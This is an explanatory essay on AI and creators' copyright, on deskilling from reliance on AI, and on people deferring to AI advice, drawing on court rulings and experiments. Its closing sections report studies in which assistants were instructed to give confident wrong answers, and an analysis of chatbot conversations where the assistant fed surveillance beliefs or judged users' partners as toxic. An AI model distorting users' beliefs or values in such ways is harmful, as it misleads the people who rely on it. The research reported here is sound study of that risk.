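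Creators also disagree with one another in the outside briefs. The documentary maker Ken Burns, the actors' union and the Hollywood writers' guilds support the publishers. Authors Alliance, the writer Kevin Kelly and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. support OpenAI, as do library associations and the American Council of the Blind. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, backs neither party. Rijo reports that it thinks training was probably fair, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably isn't. This distinction fits the existing cases well. It would leave publishers with a claim against the use that most directly takes readers from them, though novelists would gain little from it.

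### European law

European countries don't have a general fair-use defence, but a 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for "text and data mining" if they can lawfully access them and the owner hasn't reserved the rights. A commercial developer may therefore train on a web page by default, and the author has to opt out. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which helps authors find out whether their work was used.

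In Britain, the photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim, about training, during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's fallback argument that the model was an illegal copy, because the model doesn't store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over generated pictures that reproduced its watermark. Stability, rather than its users, was liable for those watermarks, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*.

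A week later, a Munich court reached a different conclusion in a case about song lyrics. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised nine German songs and that storing the lyrics in the models' parameters was itself copying. If a model contains copies, a company may infringe by offering it in Germany, wherever it was trained, but if it doesn't, the company can train it in a country with permissive laws and sell it elsewhere.

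### Who owns the output

Under US copyright law, only a human can be an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by applying to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, on 2 March 2026. That decision left the ruling in place but did not endorse it.

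Most people who make pictures with AI say that they are the authors and that the machine is their tool. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) addressed this claim after the Office received more than 10,000 public comments. It concluded that authors can use AI as a tool without losing their copyright, but that with current technology, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to be its author.

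Suppose a designer wants a picture of a lighthouse in a storm.

If someone types one sentence into an AI image generator and accepts the first image, nobody owns the copyright in that image. The user may own the copyright in the sentence, if it is original enough, but a competitor can put the image on its products without asking.

She revises the prompt 600 times, changing the light, the waves and the angle, until she gets the image she had in mind. The office still says no. It compares repeated prompting to rolling dice again, because she chose when to stop but the system determined how her words became a picture each time.

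She prints the image and paints over it by hand, replacing the sky and adding a boat. She now owns the copyright in the sky and the boat, and perhaps in how she combined them with the rest. If the competitor copies only the lighthouse, she has no claim against him.

The office had applied the same approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. It protected the text and the arrangement of the pages, which a person had created, but not the individual pictures.

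Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The US Copyright Office was willing to register his own retouching if he gave up his claim to what the AI system had produced. He refused and sued in September 2024, in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, and in 2025 he asked the court to rule without a trial. Stephen Thaler's defeat doesn't decide this case, because Thaler listed an AI system as the author, while Allen says he is the author himself.

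Allen's best argument compares prompting to photography. A photographer can press a button once and own the result, although the camera makes the image. The office would answer that she chose where to stand, what to include and when to press. Those choices set her apart from someone who types one sentence, but less so from someone who revises prompts hundreds of times, and some photographers take their best pictures by luck. The office said its conclusion could change if prompts came to give people more control, so better image tools may strengthen claims like his.

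OpenAI's terms of service assign to the user all of the company's rights in an output, "if any", so the user may receive none. If a designer makes a picture of a lighthouse with OpenAI's tools, the assignment stops the company from later claiming it. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. A competitor who copies the picture from the designer's website has made no agreement about it with her or OpenAI, so she needs a right that applies to everyone, and only copyright law can create one.

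This rule gives publishers a small reason to keep hiring illustrators. A publisher that generates a book cover and uses it unchanged can't stop others from copying the image. That may matter for a long-running series, but it hardly matters for an illustration in a single news article.

### Evidence on creators' incomes

Freelance marketplaces provide the best evidence on whether AI is displacing creators, because they record jobs and payments month by month. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared Upwork freelancers in exposed occupations with others on the site, before and after new AI tools appeared. After ChatGPT launched, freelancers who sold writing services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. After image generators came out in 2022, freelancers who sold images and design got 3.7% fewer jobs and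 earned 9.4% less. The losses were no smaller for the most highly rated freelancers.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, employers' job posts for work that AI could readily do, such as writing and coding, had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual work. Image generators cut posts for image-making by 17%.

These declines are much larger than the drop in jobs for Upwork freelancers, but the two studies measured different things. A freelancer who finds fewer posts can bid on more of them or move to other work. Both studies cover only the first months of tools far weaker than those of 2026, so the losses may well be larger now. Neither covers novelists or musicians, who earn much of their money from royalties.

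*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) comes closer to testing market dilution. It examines a stock image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated pictures. The new images crowded out some of the artists who didn't use AI, but customers bought more images overall. The market dilution Chhabria described therefore appears to occur in at least one market, and buyers there seem to have gained from it.

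Surveys give more alarming figures but are less reliable. When Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members and other creators in early 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, and respondents can't always know why a client stopped hiring them.

None of this evidence shows that training without consent caused the losses. A client can replace illustrators with AI whether or not the model's maker paid for its data. Adobe's image generator competes with illustrators even though it is trained largely on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. In its brief for OpenAI, the Department of Justice lists displacement among the benefits of AI, giving the example of a small publication that can generate a picture for an article that "otherwise might require a photographer or license".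 A creator who sues over training may win money, but she is unlikely to get the commissions back.

### Moral claims apart from the law

Gebru and her co-authors called training on other people's work "massive data theft". A practice can be legal and still wrong, so the rulings don't settle whether this one is. Critics object to it for four reasons, which support different conclusions.

One argument for writers' claims on AI companies is that writers worked to produce the books and the companies now profit from that work. It draws on the 17th-century philosopher John Locke, who thought people come to own things by working on them. American law doesn't accept this idea as the basis of copyright. The Department of Justice quotes the Supreme Court: "The primary objective of copyright is not to reward the labor of authors". The argument still has some moral force, because the models would be useless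 without the writing. But authors have also learned from earlier authors they never paid, and any one person's contribution to a model is tiny. If a company set aside $1 billion a year for the creators of ten million works, that would come to $100 per work. Labour therefore supports a claim to some payment, probably a modest one, but doesn't obviously give writers a right to refuse the use of their work.

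Another reason is personal expression. On this view a poem or a painting is partly an extension of the person who made it, so using it against her wishes wrongs her even if she loses no money. This is persuasive when a model copies a singer's voice or makes pictures in the style of one living illustrator under her name, but less so when an artist's work is one of millions and leaves no recognisable trace in the model's output. Copyright helps little even in the clearer cases, because it doesn't protect style. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed, for now, a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers derived from his art. The artist hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

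The argument from incentives is about the public more than the author. It holds that societies grant copyright so that people will keep making things, and that fewer people will write if AI output makes writing unprofitable. The freelance studies found falling incomes but did not measure how much people created. AI also makes many kinds of work cheaper to produce, so the public could end up with more books, though perhaps fewer that took years to write. And incentives can't justify paying for books finished decades ago, since a payment now could not have encouraged anyone to write them.

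Creators stress consent most, and this claim doesn't depend on money. Someone who published a novel in 1995 could not have agreed to its use in training a language model, because nobody could have told her about it. The usual reply is that publishing has always meant giving up some control, since anyone may read a novel, learn from it and write a rival one without asking. The digital rights group EFF argues that rights holders should not be able to restrict learning "by anyone", and OpenAI has asked the government to protect a "freedom to learn", TechSpot reported. Alsup similarly likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, because no teacher enables one person to produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

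The reply shows that "theft" is the wrong word, because an author whose novel a company trains on still has the novel and can still sell it. But the comparison with human readers leaves out scale. Someone who finishes a book a week for 60 years reads about 3,100 books, and Anthropic downloaded more than 2,000 times that many copies. People came to accept free learning from published work when every learner was a person who had a limited lifetime and had to do her own writing. They might not have accepted the same rule for machines, and hardly anyone asked them.

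If consent matters, so does the default when an author says nothing. The EU's opt-out puts the burden on the author to object. Like the cheaper Office plan that Microsoft left out of its emails, it helps only people who know about it. Timing also matters, because a company can leave a novel out of its next model but can't easily remove the novel's influence from one it has already trained.

### Whether paid licences favour the largest companies

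Critics of concentrated power have a reason to hesitate before demanding strict licensing. The Department of Justice argues that only the largest technology companies may be able to afford the fees, which would create an oligopoly in AI, and that most of the money would go to big media companies because they own the most text.

A rough calculation supports this. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a licence under which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for three years, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, 100,000 books would cost $500 million. That is less than 0.2% of the $300 billion that four technology companies expected to spend on data centres and related infrastructure in 2025, but most startups and every university would be unable to afford it. The Ross case is also a warning. A startup lost to a far larger company that already trained its own AI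 on the same headnotes, and the cost of the lawsuit had forced the startup to close in 2021, long before the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

However, companies have trained on unlicensed work for years, and the industry is still concentrated. The need for chips and data centres already keeps most newcomers from building frontier models, so free data does little to help them compete. It helps more with smaller models and with open-weight models, whose developers don't earn revenue from each use that could cover royalties.

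The department's argument also applies more to flat fees than to payment in general, because a charge set as a share of revenue would cost a startup little and a university nothing. The department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible, and it notes that the president has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many rights holders. Such a scheme could also pay individual writers whom no AI company would contact. But it would normally give them a share of the money without a right to refuse the use of their work, so it would satisfy people who care about labour more than those who care about consent.

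## Dependence on automated systems and the loss of skill

Critics of dependence on automated systems warn that people who let a machine do their work may forget how to do it, or never learn, and then have to accept whatever terms the machine's owner sets. Losing an ability this way, or failing to acquire it, is called deskilling. It differs from losing work to a machine, as when an illustrator who can still draw loses commissions to an image generator.

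### Use, reliance and dependence

A driver who knows her city and turns on satellite navigation to avoid traffic is using it as a tool. If she stops reading road signs because the directions are nearly always right, she relies on it. She depends on it once it becomes hard to do without, perhaps because she now delivers parcels in a town where she has never had to find her own way.

Dependence and loss of skill can occur separately. A blind person who has an AI model read her mail to her hasn't lost any skill, but she would be much worse off without the model. Many people have forgotten how to develop film without becoming dependent on anyone.

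Suppose a student solves 60% of problems before she uses AI, 90% with it and 60% after it is removed. Her score falls 30 points when she loses the AI, but she is as skilled as she was before she used it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) calls this drop a "tool-removal cost" and warns against mistaking it for a loss of skill. To find out whether AI held her back, researchers need to compare her with a similar student who practised without it. If he now solves 70%, using AI held her improvement back by ten points. Most experiments on AI and skill measure this kind of missed learning.

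### Emerson's equation

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, connected dependence to power in a single equation:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson gave no formula for combining these two factors, which he considered an empirical question.

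People who can do a task themselves have an alternative to paying an AI company for it. A shop owner who can write her own adverts can refuse to pay when an AI company doubles the price of the model she uses to write them. If she and her staff have forgotten how, and other AI companies charge as much, she will probably pay. Deskilling can therefore give AI companies power that their market shares don't measure.

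Dependence can also be mutual. Microsoft and OpenAI each needed the other, so neither could dictate terms. An AI company needs almost nothing from a single subscriber, so it holds nearly all the power in that relationship. Emerson listed four ways for the weaker party to restore the balance. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, find it elsewhere, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to dealing with them, as couriers do when they form a union. Getting used to the stronger party's demands doesn't restore the balance, because a user who stops minding that her assistant reads her email is just as exposed to its maker's next demand.

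Emerson was describing relationships in general, including those between parents and children, and he didn't claim that such power wrongs anyone. Critics who think it wrongs people need an argument like Pettit's.

### Fifteen minutes with an AI helper

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The control group did all 15 alone. Everyone could skip problems and got the same pay however well they did.

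The researchers repeated the fraction experiment with a better design and then tested reading comprehension, using practice questions for an American university entrance test. Each session took about 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the final three questions, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: controls | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
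|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the original fraction experiment is unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the experiment compared the better three quarters of the control group with nearly everyone in the AI group. In the extreme case where none of the excluded people could have solved any of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

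In the replication, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluded people based on their results, losing about 12% of each group. They also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and later removed it, so both groups lost a form of help. The gap shrank to six points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance and amounts to one fewer problem solved for every five or six people.

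The paper also claims that AI makes people give up sooner. The evidence comes mainly from the reading experiment, where the AI group skipped roughly 20 questions in total and the control group skipped a handful. In the replication, the difference in skip rates (10% against 7%) was not statistically significant. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, and participants lost no money by hurrying because their pay didn't depend on their answers.

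After the replication, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls, and skipped less often than the answer-seekers. The most likely reason is that the answer-seekers got less practice with fractions. One of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one, which the controls had worked through but the answer-seekers may have only copied the answer to. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers may make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

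However, participants chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they had ignored it had much the same experience as the controls, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the controls. They were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, from the start. If so, some of those who asked the AI for answers were probably weaker or less motivated from the start, and the three easy problems at the beginning may not have revealed this.

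### Pupils and programmers

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a longer trial in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with their textbook and notes, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Fan (2026) summarises the results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice but only about as well as the textbook group in the exam, so they apparently learned nothing extra. The trial took place in one school and tested pupils on what they had just practised, so it reveals little about what they remembered by the end of term.

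Using AI can impair learning even among adults at work, who may have more reason to learn than pupils do. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower (about 15 percentage points, though the paper calls it 17%). The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

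The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Those who asked the AI only about concepts averaged 65%, while those who let it write everything averaged 39%. However, these groups had only seven and four members, who chose their own approach. The study's main weaknesses are its small sample and a quiz given minutes after the task. Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and employs Tamkin, says the study doesn't resolve whether quiz scores predict longer-term skill. The company had little commercial reason to publish this result, which makes it somewhat more credible.

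AI can sometimes improve learning. Fan also describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In a trial with 968 people, participants practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved a great deal. In both cases the people who gained had done the work themselves, which fits the results from Turkey.

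### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experts can lose an ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). If lost skill explains the whole drop, they missed adenomas in about 39 of the 648 later patients.

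Loss of skill may not explain the whole drop. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to periods with or without AI, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. They also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. If doctors had become busier, they would have found less for reasons unrelated to AI.

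A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
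| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. But the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill among the seven less experienced doctors. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone, and all seven were still gaining experience, which would hide some decline.

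### Whether the losses last

None of the experiments by Liu, Bastani, or Shen and Tamkin shows a lasting loss of skill, because the researchers tested people soon after they used AI. The Polish study covered only three months, when the doctors still had access to the AI.

A few studies have measured longer-term effects. Barcaui gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils. After pupils took up AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams, according to Trattner. Pupils chose when to start, so the estimate depends on assuming that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed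 similar paths. That assumption would fail if pupils turned to AI because they had begun to struggle.

Rismanchian and colleagues found a similar pattern in 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, pupils spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. They did better on unsupervised tests and worse on supervised ones. This is hard to explain unless some pupils were using AI to answer, but it doesn't show how much each of them would have learned without AI.

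These longer studies make a lasting effect on pupils more plausible, but they mostly concern things that pupils never learned. There is less evidence that working adults lose skills they already have. Pilots who rarely fly by hand do get worse, especially at navigation and remembering procedures, as Trattner notes, but flight automation is much older than language models. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concluded in October that existing studies don't establish how much harm relying on AI does or how long it lasts. Fan draws the same conclusion about learning across whole populations. AI companies can see what millions of people ask for but not what those people can do without AI, and the experiments that test this seldom have more than a thousand participants.

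### How organisations get locked in

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its employees does, when the people who have it leave and no one has been trained to replace them. Fan cites economists who worry that firms are automating the simple tasks on which junior staff used to learn, and early evidence that firms adopting AI have hired fewer juniors. Each firm can hope to recruit experienced people from other firms later, but that won't work if they have all stopped training juniors.

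Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier or system costs so much that the user stays even when dissatisfied. Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for an AI model, and a rival offers an equally good one for $800,000. Switching would cost $900,000, because staff would have to rewrite instructions, test everything again and learn the new model's quirks. Over three years the firm would save only $600,000 in fees, so it stays. Its supplier could raise the price to $1.1 million a year, $300,000 more than the rival charges, before the firm would do better by leaving.

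On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese open-weight models. The companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their estimate may be too high for companies that use a model unmodified, since they can often switch to another fairly quickly. It is more believable for companies that have customised a model with their own data and built products around it.

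By Emerson's reasoning, though, the Chinese developers have less power over these companies than the word "lock-in" suggests. Airbnb can keep running a model it has downloaded whatever the developer does, and depends on the developer only for improvements. A firm that builds its products on a closed American model could lose access if the owner withdrew it. The chairs' main worry is security, and a flaw in a model that companies can't quickly remove would be a risk even if the developer had no bargaining power. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. A ban would force some companies to take on the work and expense of switching now, and better American models would give all of them an alternative.

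### The calculator objection

People have also lost skills by relying on calculators and satellite navigation, but hardly anyone wants to give up these tools. People who no longer do long division by hand have used the time for something else. A defender of AI can argue that using it to write a routine letter or look up a programming command is no different.

Liu and colleagues reply that children need fractions to learn algebra, and need to read well before they can read critically, even if machines can do both. This is a good reason to keep AI out of some lessons, but it doesn't apply to adults who learned fractions long ago. Fan replies more broadly that schools responded to earlier machines, which took over routine mental work, by teaching the harder kinds, but students now hand over the harder kinds too. When Anthropic classified 574,740 student conversations with its Claude models,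 creating something new accounted for 39.8% and analysis for 30.2%. These figures count what students asked for, so they don't measure what students failed to learn, and some will have asked for comments on an essay they had already written.

The old tools also differ from AI in who controls them. A calculator is almost never wrong, costs a few dollars and works without its maker's permission. If one company stopped selling calculators, another would take its place, so by Emerson's equation the makers have almost no power over people who can't divide without one. Satellite navigation is a closer comparison, because it depends on satellites that governments run. A closed AI model makes mistakes that are harder to spot, and its owner can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. An open-weight model on the user's own computer is more like a calculator in who controls it, though it still makes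 mistakes.

### When losing a skill does harm

Not every lost skill is a harm, as the calculator objection shows. But losing a skill is harmful when people still need it to check the machine, to cope when the machine fails or to bargain with its owner.

| Skill | To check the machine | To cope when it fails | To bargain with its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | Rarely, since a rough estimate catches most slips | No, another calculator is close by | No, many companies make them |
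| Finding the way without satellite navigation | Sometimes | Yes for an ambulance driver, seldom for a commuter | Hardly ever |
| Finding errors in code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if changing models is expensive |
| Spotting adenomas unaided | Yes | Yes | Somewhat, since a hospital could stop paying for the AI |

Programming is the most worrying case in the table because Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap in the skill that programmers need to check AI's work. They expect AI agents to widen the gap, since an agent requires its user to ask fewer questions. But if models become so accurate that people can no longer find their errors, human checking will matter less, and another model may do it better. A firm would still need people who understand its code if it wanted to leave its AI supplier.

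Some skills matter only because later skills depend on them. A ten-year-old needs to learn fractions to become an engineer who can check an AI system's design, even though she doesn't need them to check a calculator. Not everybody needs every skill, but a hospital needs enough doctors who can work unaided when the system is down, just as an airline needs pilots who can land by hand.

Practising without AI to maintain a skill can also harm patients. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, a doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year and does every tenth one unaided to stay in practice would miss adenomas in about four more patients a year. Most of these adenomas would be small and might never become dangerous, but a hospital that wants its doctors to manage without AI has to decide whether maintaining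 their skill justifies missing them.

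## Handing judgment over to an AI assistant

People can keep their skills and still let an AI system decide what is true, what matters and what to do. For example, a doctor who can find adenomas unaided may stop looking for them once software has marked the screen. Such deference is harder to measure than lost skill, because taking good advice is usually sensible.

### Offloading, surrender, deference and disempowerment

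Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to work out the monthly payments on a loan to repair her roof, then uses the figure in her own plans. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means handing a narrow task to a tool while keeping control of the larger problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) credits the term to Risko and Gilbert and gives the example of doing arithmetic on a calculator.

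Someone who asks an AI assistant whether to sell her house, glances at its advice to sell and calls an estate agent has let the assistant decide for her. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny.

She may also ask whether she would owe tax on the sale. She can't follow the tax code, but the assistant has agreed with her accountant on her last ten questions, and she could correct a mistake later. Accepting the answer without checking it is reasonable deference, because she has good grounds to think the assistant knows more than she does here. This differs from surrender because she has a reason for her trust and would withdraw it if that reason no longer held, though an onlooker might not be able to see the difference.

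*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines situational disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgments that are not authentically one's own, or actions at odds with one's values. This depends on how things turn out for the user, however carefully she decided. A user who reasonably trusts an assistant's outdated tax rule still ends up with a false belief. If she lets the assistant decide whether to sell an asset, and selling is what she really wanted, she is not situationally disempowered.

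### How often the assistant has to be right

Shaw and Nave tested cognitive surrender in three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

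In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80%.

The 80% figure overstates how often people abandoned a better answer. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer the assistant gave. If the whole drop in accuracy came from puzzles on which people opened the chat, wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations. Most of the others who followed it would probably have been wrong anyway.

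Whether the assistant helps on average depends on how often it is right. If it is right with probability *p*, the gains and losses balance when

25*p* = 15(1 − *p*), so *p* = 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5%

The unrounded figures give a break-even point of about 36%, but this is for having access to the assistant, which many participants never opened. The table also includes the people in the later experiments who opened the chat at least twice. "Alone" is the score of everyone in the same condition on one puzzle without the assistant, except in the first row, where it comes from a separate group.

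| Group | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access, experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Frequent users, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 44% |
| Frequent users, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 35% |
| Frequent users, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 31% |
| Frequent users, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 53% |

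Someone who copied every answer from an AI would be right as often as the AI, so copying would help her only if the AI were right more often than she is. An accountant who gets 95% of tax questions right would do worse by copying an assistant that gets 90% right, though most of her clients would do better.

The case for deference gets stronger as models improve. If an assistant were right 95% of the time and people used it as they did in the first experiment, the share of puzzles they solved would be about 23 percentage points higher than if they worked alone. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that switching off thought can be good in many cases, but that he doesn't want it to happen in education or health care.

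### What the average leaves out

An accuracy rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose an assistant gives a shop owner 99 good answers that save her $20 each and one bad answer about her lease that costs her $10,000. The assistant was right 99% of the time, but she is $8,020 worse off. She only needs to check the answer about the lease, but to do that she has to recognize which questions could lead to a large loss if the answer is wrong.

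People can learn to check an assistant's advice. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. People seldom get such quick feedback in everyday life, and users of a more accurate assistant would have fewer mistakes to learn from.

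Access to the assistant also made people more confident than their results justified. In the first experiment, where about half the advice was wrong, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77% and solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 65% and 46% in the control group. Shaw and Nave later asked about each answer separately and found that people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

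*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer questions or decline to. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the researchers chose a model that nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask for its advice declined 3%. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. When people were shown the advice without asking for it, as with AI summaries in search results, they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without it.

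The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked an unreliable model, so many of them may have had good reason to defer to it. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models frequently got most of the film questions right, although all three they checked failed the hardest one. But people almost stopped saying "I don't know", which should worry even an optimist, because someone who has adopted a wrong answer, unlike someone who admits ignorance, has no reason to look for a better source.

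### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Puzzles and film questions have correct answers, but many of the questions people bring to an assistant don't. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- Reality distortion, where the assistant may lead someone to a false belief. In severe cases it treated coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance.
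- Value judgment distortion, where someone lets the assistant settle moral questions. Users asked "am I wrong", and it called their partners toxic or told them to leave.
- Action distortion, where someone hands over decisions or actions that express her values. Some users had it write every message to a love interest, including when to send each one.

The researchers used Claude models to sort the private conversations so that people didn't have to read them. A small model removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion, and searched the moderate and severe cases for signs of actual harm, such as regret. It also summarised what had happened, and software grouped similar summaries.

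Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1% for software development, the largest category of use.

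If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 severe cases, and the measured 0.076% would mean 76,000. These are conversations rather than people, and one person with a fixed belief could account for many of them. Rates may be quite different for other companies' models and users.

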